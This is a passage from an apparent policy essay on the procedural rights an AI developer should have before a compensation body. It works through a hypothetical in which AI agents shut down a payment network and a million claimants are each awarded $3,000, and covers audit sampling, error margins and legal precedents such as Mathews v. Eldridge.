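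In 1993 Lind and other researchers published a study of individuals and companies whose lawsuits had gone to non-binding arbitration in American federal courts. Litigants who thought the procedure fair were more likely to accept the arbitrator's award instead of going to trial. But these were ordinary lawsuits, so the study is a weak guide to how a multinational company would respond to a bill for billions. Such a company has lawyers who estimate the value of an appeal and directors who answer to shareholders. BP negotiated its own settlement formula and still appealed when it cost more than BP had expected.

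There is even less evidence that a fair hearing makes states more willing to accept an award. Eritrea and Ethiopia both had a full hearing, and neither paid. Whatever a government thought of the hearing, it may accept an award because it wants better relations with a neighbour, or reject it because an election is close. Dignity is therefore the least useful of Hovell's three reasons for due process when the party is a company or a state. Accuracy and the need for outsiders to trust the body are better reasons. A fair hearing may not make a developer content to pay, but it removes one of the developer's better arguments for refusing.

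### A million claims of $3,000

A hypothetical case helps show which rights would be worth their cost. Suppose a developer's AI agents shut down a payment network, and a compensation body awards a fixed $3,000 to each of one million people who lost access to their money. The developer owes $3 billion.

If the developer could have a half-day hearing on each of a million claims, the hearings would take 500,000 days. Twenty panels, each sitting 200 days a year, would need 125 years to finish them, and most claimants would die before their hearing.

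The developer could instead contest the rules that apply to everyone and then audit a random sample of 1,000 claims. At half a day each, the same 20 panels could examine the sample in 25 working days. Suppose they found that 40 of the 1,000 people were not entitled to anything, an error rate of 4 per cent. The best estimate for all the claims would be:

1,000,000 × 4% × $3,000 = $120 million

A sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The 95 per cent margin of error for this sample is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points either way. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the overpayment from about $84 million to $156 million. Auditing 4,000 claims would halve the margin and narrow the overpayment range to about $102–138 million.

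The estimate also limits how much it is worth spending to check each claim. An overpayment of $120 million across a million claims is $120 per claim. Hearings that cost more than $120 each would therefore cost more than they saved, even if they caught every bad claim, and a half-day hearing with three commissioners would exceed that amount. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. It held that the process due depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the public cost of providing them.

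The common rules would matter much more to the developer than the bad claims. If the average person had lost only $2,500, the fixed payment would be $500 too high and the developer would overpay by $500 million, more than four times the estimated cost of the bad claims. One well-prepared hearing could correct the payment amount.

American courts have disagreed about sampling claims. In 1996 a federal appeals court approved it in a case against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former ruler of the Philippines. Some 9,500 people had claims for torture, killings and disappearances, and a court-appointed expert examined 137 chosen at random. The court applied a version of the *Mathews* test and decided that the estate's interest in not paying invalid claims did not justify thousands of separate trials. But in 2011 the Supreme Court rejected "Trial by Formula" in a discrimination case against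 Walmart, because the company was entitled to raise its defences against individual employees. A treaty or statute that set a fixed payment from the start would be less open to this objection, since it could leave fewer individual defences to lose.

A random audit can also miss a large fraud. If one dishonest agent filed 2,000 false claims, the claims would cost the developer $6 million, but a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of them. The developer should therefore also receive anonymous data on who submitted the claims, when and from where, so that it can point out suspicious groups of claims.

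The audit should cover rejected claims too. Suppose the body had turned away another 200,000 people, and a sample showed that 5 per cent of them deserved payment. The body would owe 10,000 people a total of $30 million. An audit limited to overpayments would miss these people and so favour the developer.

### Rights at each stage

The table shows one possible way to separate the rights a developer should always have from those a compensation body's founders could add. This division draws on the hypothetical case and on Iraq's experience, and none of the proposals includes it.

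| Stage | Right of the payer | Status | Victims' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Notice, the evidence, a written answer, a hearing before independent decision-makers, and reasons | Minimum | Nobody receives money until the hearing is over |
| Liability | A share in choosing the decision-makers | Optional | The payer's choices may protect it or cause delay |
| Rule-making | Draft rules and the studies behind them, with time to comment and a hearing on disputed points | Minimum | A large company can afford many more experts than its victims |
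| Rule-making | Power to reject the payment formula | Optional | The payer can hold out for a lower sum |
| Individual claims | Random audits of small claims; the file and a chance to reply for large ones | Minimum | Honest people may have to prove their losses twice |
| Individual claims | The name and file of every small claimant | Optional | A company would receive private details about people who accuse it |
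| Individual claims | A hearing on every small claim | Optional | Most claimants would never be paid |
| Review | Correction of errors, and independent review of liability, common rules and large awards | Minimum | One appeal can stop payments to everyone |
| Review | An appeal against every small award | Optional | Defending an award could cost more than it is worth |

The liability hearing is the minimum right that victims would find hardest to accept, because they may need money at once. A fund that already held contributions from developers or insurers could make interim payments. Paying $500 to each of the million victims in the hypothetical case would cost $500 million. If the developer then won, the victims would keep the money and the fund would bear the loss. The EU's power to act quickly on an apparent violation is only a partial precedent, because it protects the public but doesn't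 compensate anyone.

The right to a hearing should also come with a duty to disclose. A developer that withheld its logs could lose the right to dispute whatever the logs would have settled. This would be harsh if the logs contained other customers' data, but the developer could give the logs to outside experts under terms like the EU's.

Victims have good reason to worry about the imbalance in expertise at the rule-making stage. The developer will know its system better than anyone, and it can hire economists to argue that $3,000 is too much. The body could pay for lawyers and experts to represent claimants as a group. If it spent $10 million on each side, the total would be less than 1 per cent of the $3 billion at stake. Claimants' experts should see the same studies and logs as the developer's.

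Host states may refuse to join without some of the optional rights, most likely a share in choosing the decision-makers, since Eritrea, Ethiopia, Iran and the United States all had one. Victims could reasonably accept this if neutral members held the deciding votes and a fixed deadline prevented either side from stalling. A power to reject the formula would be more dangerous once an accident had happened, because every month of argument would put more pressure on victims to settle. Developers could negotiate the formula before any accident, when nobody knows which of them will have to pay.

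Someone has to bear the cost of the errors that the audits reveal. Under the sampling rule that Eritrea and Ethiopia never used, the 4 per cent error rate would cut each person's payment from $3,000 to $2,880. The fund could instead pay everyone in full and credit the developer with the estimated $120 million. That would be kinder to victims, but other developers, insurers or governments would have to make up the difference.

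Large claims need individual treatment. If a bank claimed $400 million in losses from the shutdown, that claim alone would be more than three times the estimated overpayment on all the small claims. The developer should see the bank's file and have a fixed period to answer it, while small claims are heard first or by separate panels.

Review stopped payments to businesses claiming against BP, but it need not stop every payment. If the developer argued on appeal that each victim should receive $2,500 instead of $3,000, the body could pay everyone $2,500 straight away and hold back only the disputed $500. Victims would have $2.5 billion of the $3 billion while the court decided. An appeal against liability is more difficult, because the developer would be disputing the whole sum. The court could let payments continue if the fund could repay the developer after a successful appeal, so that victims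 would not have to give back money they had already spent.
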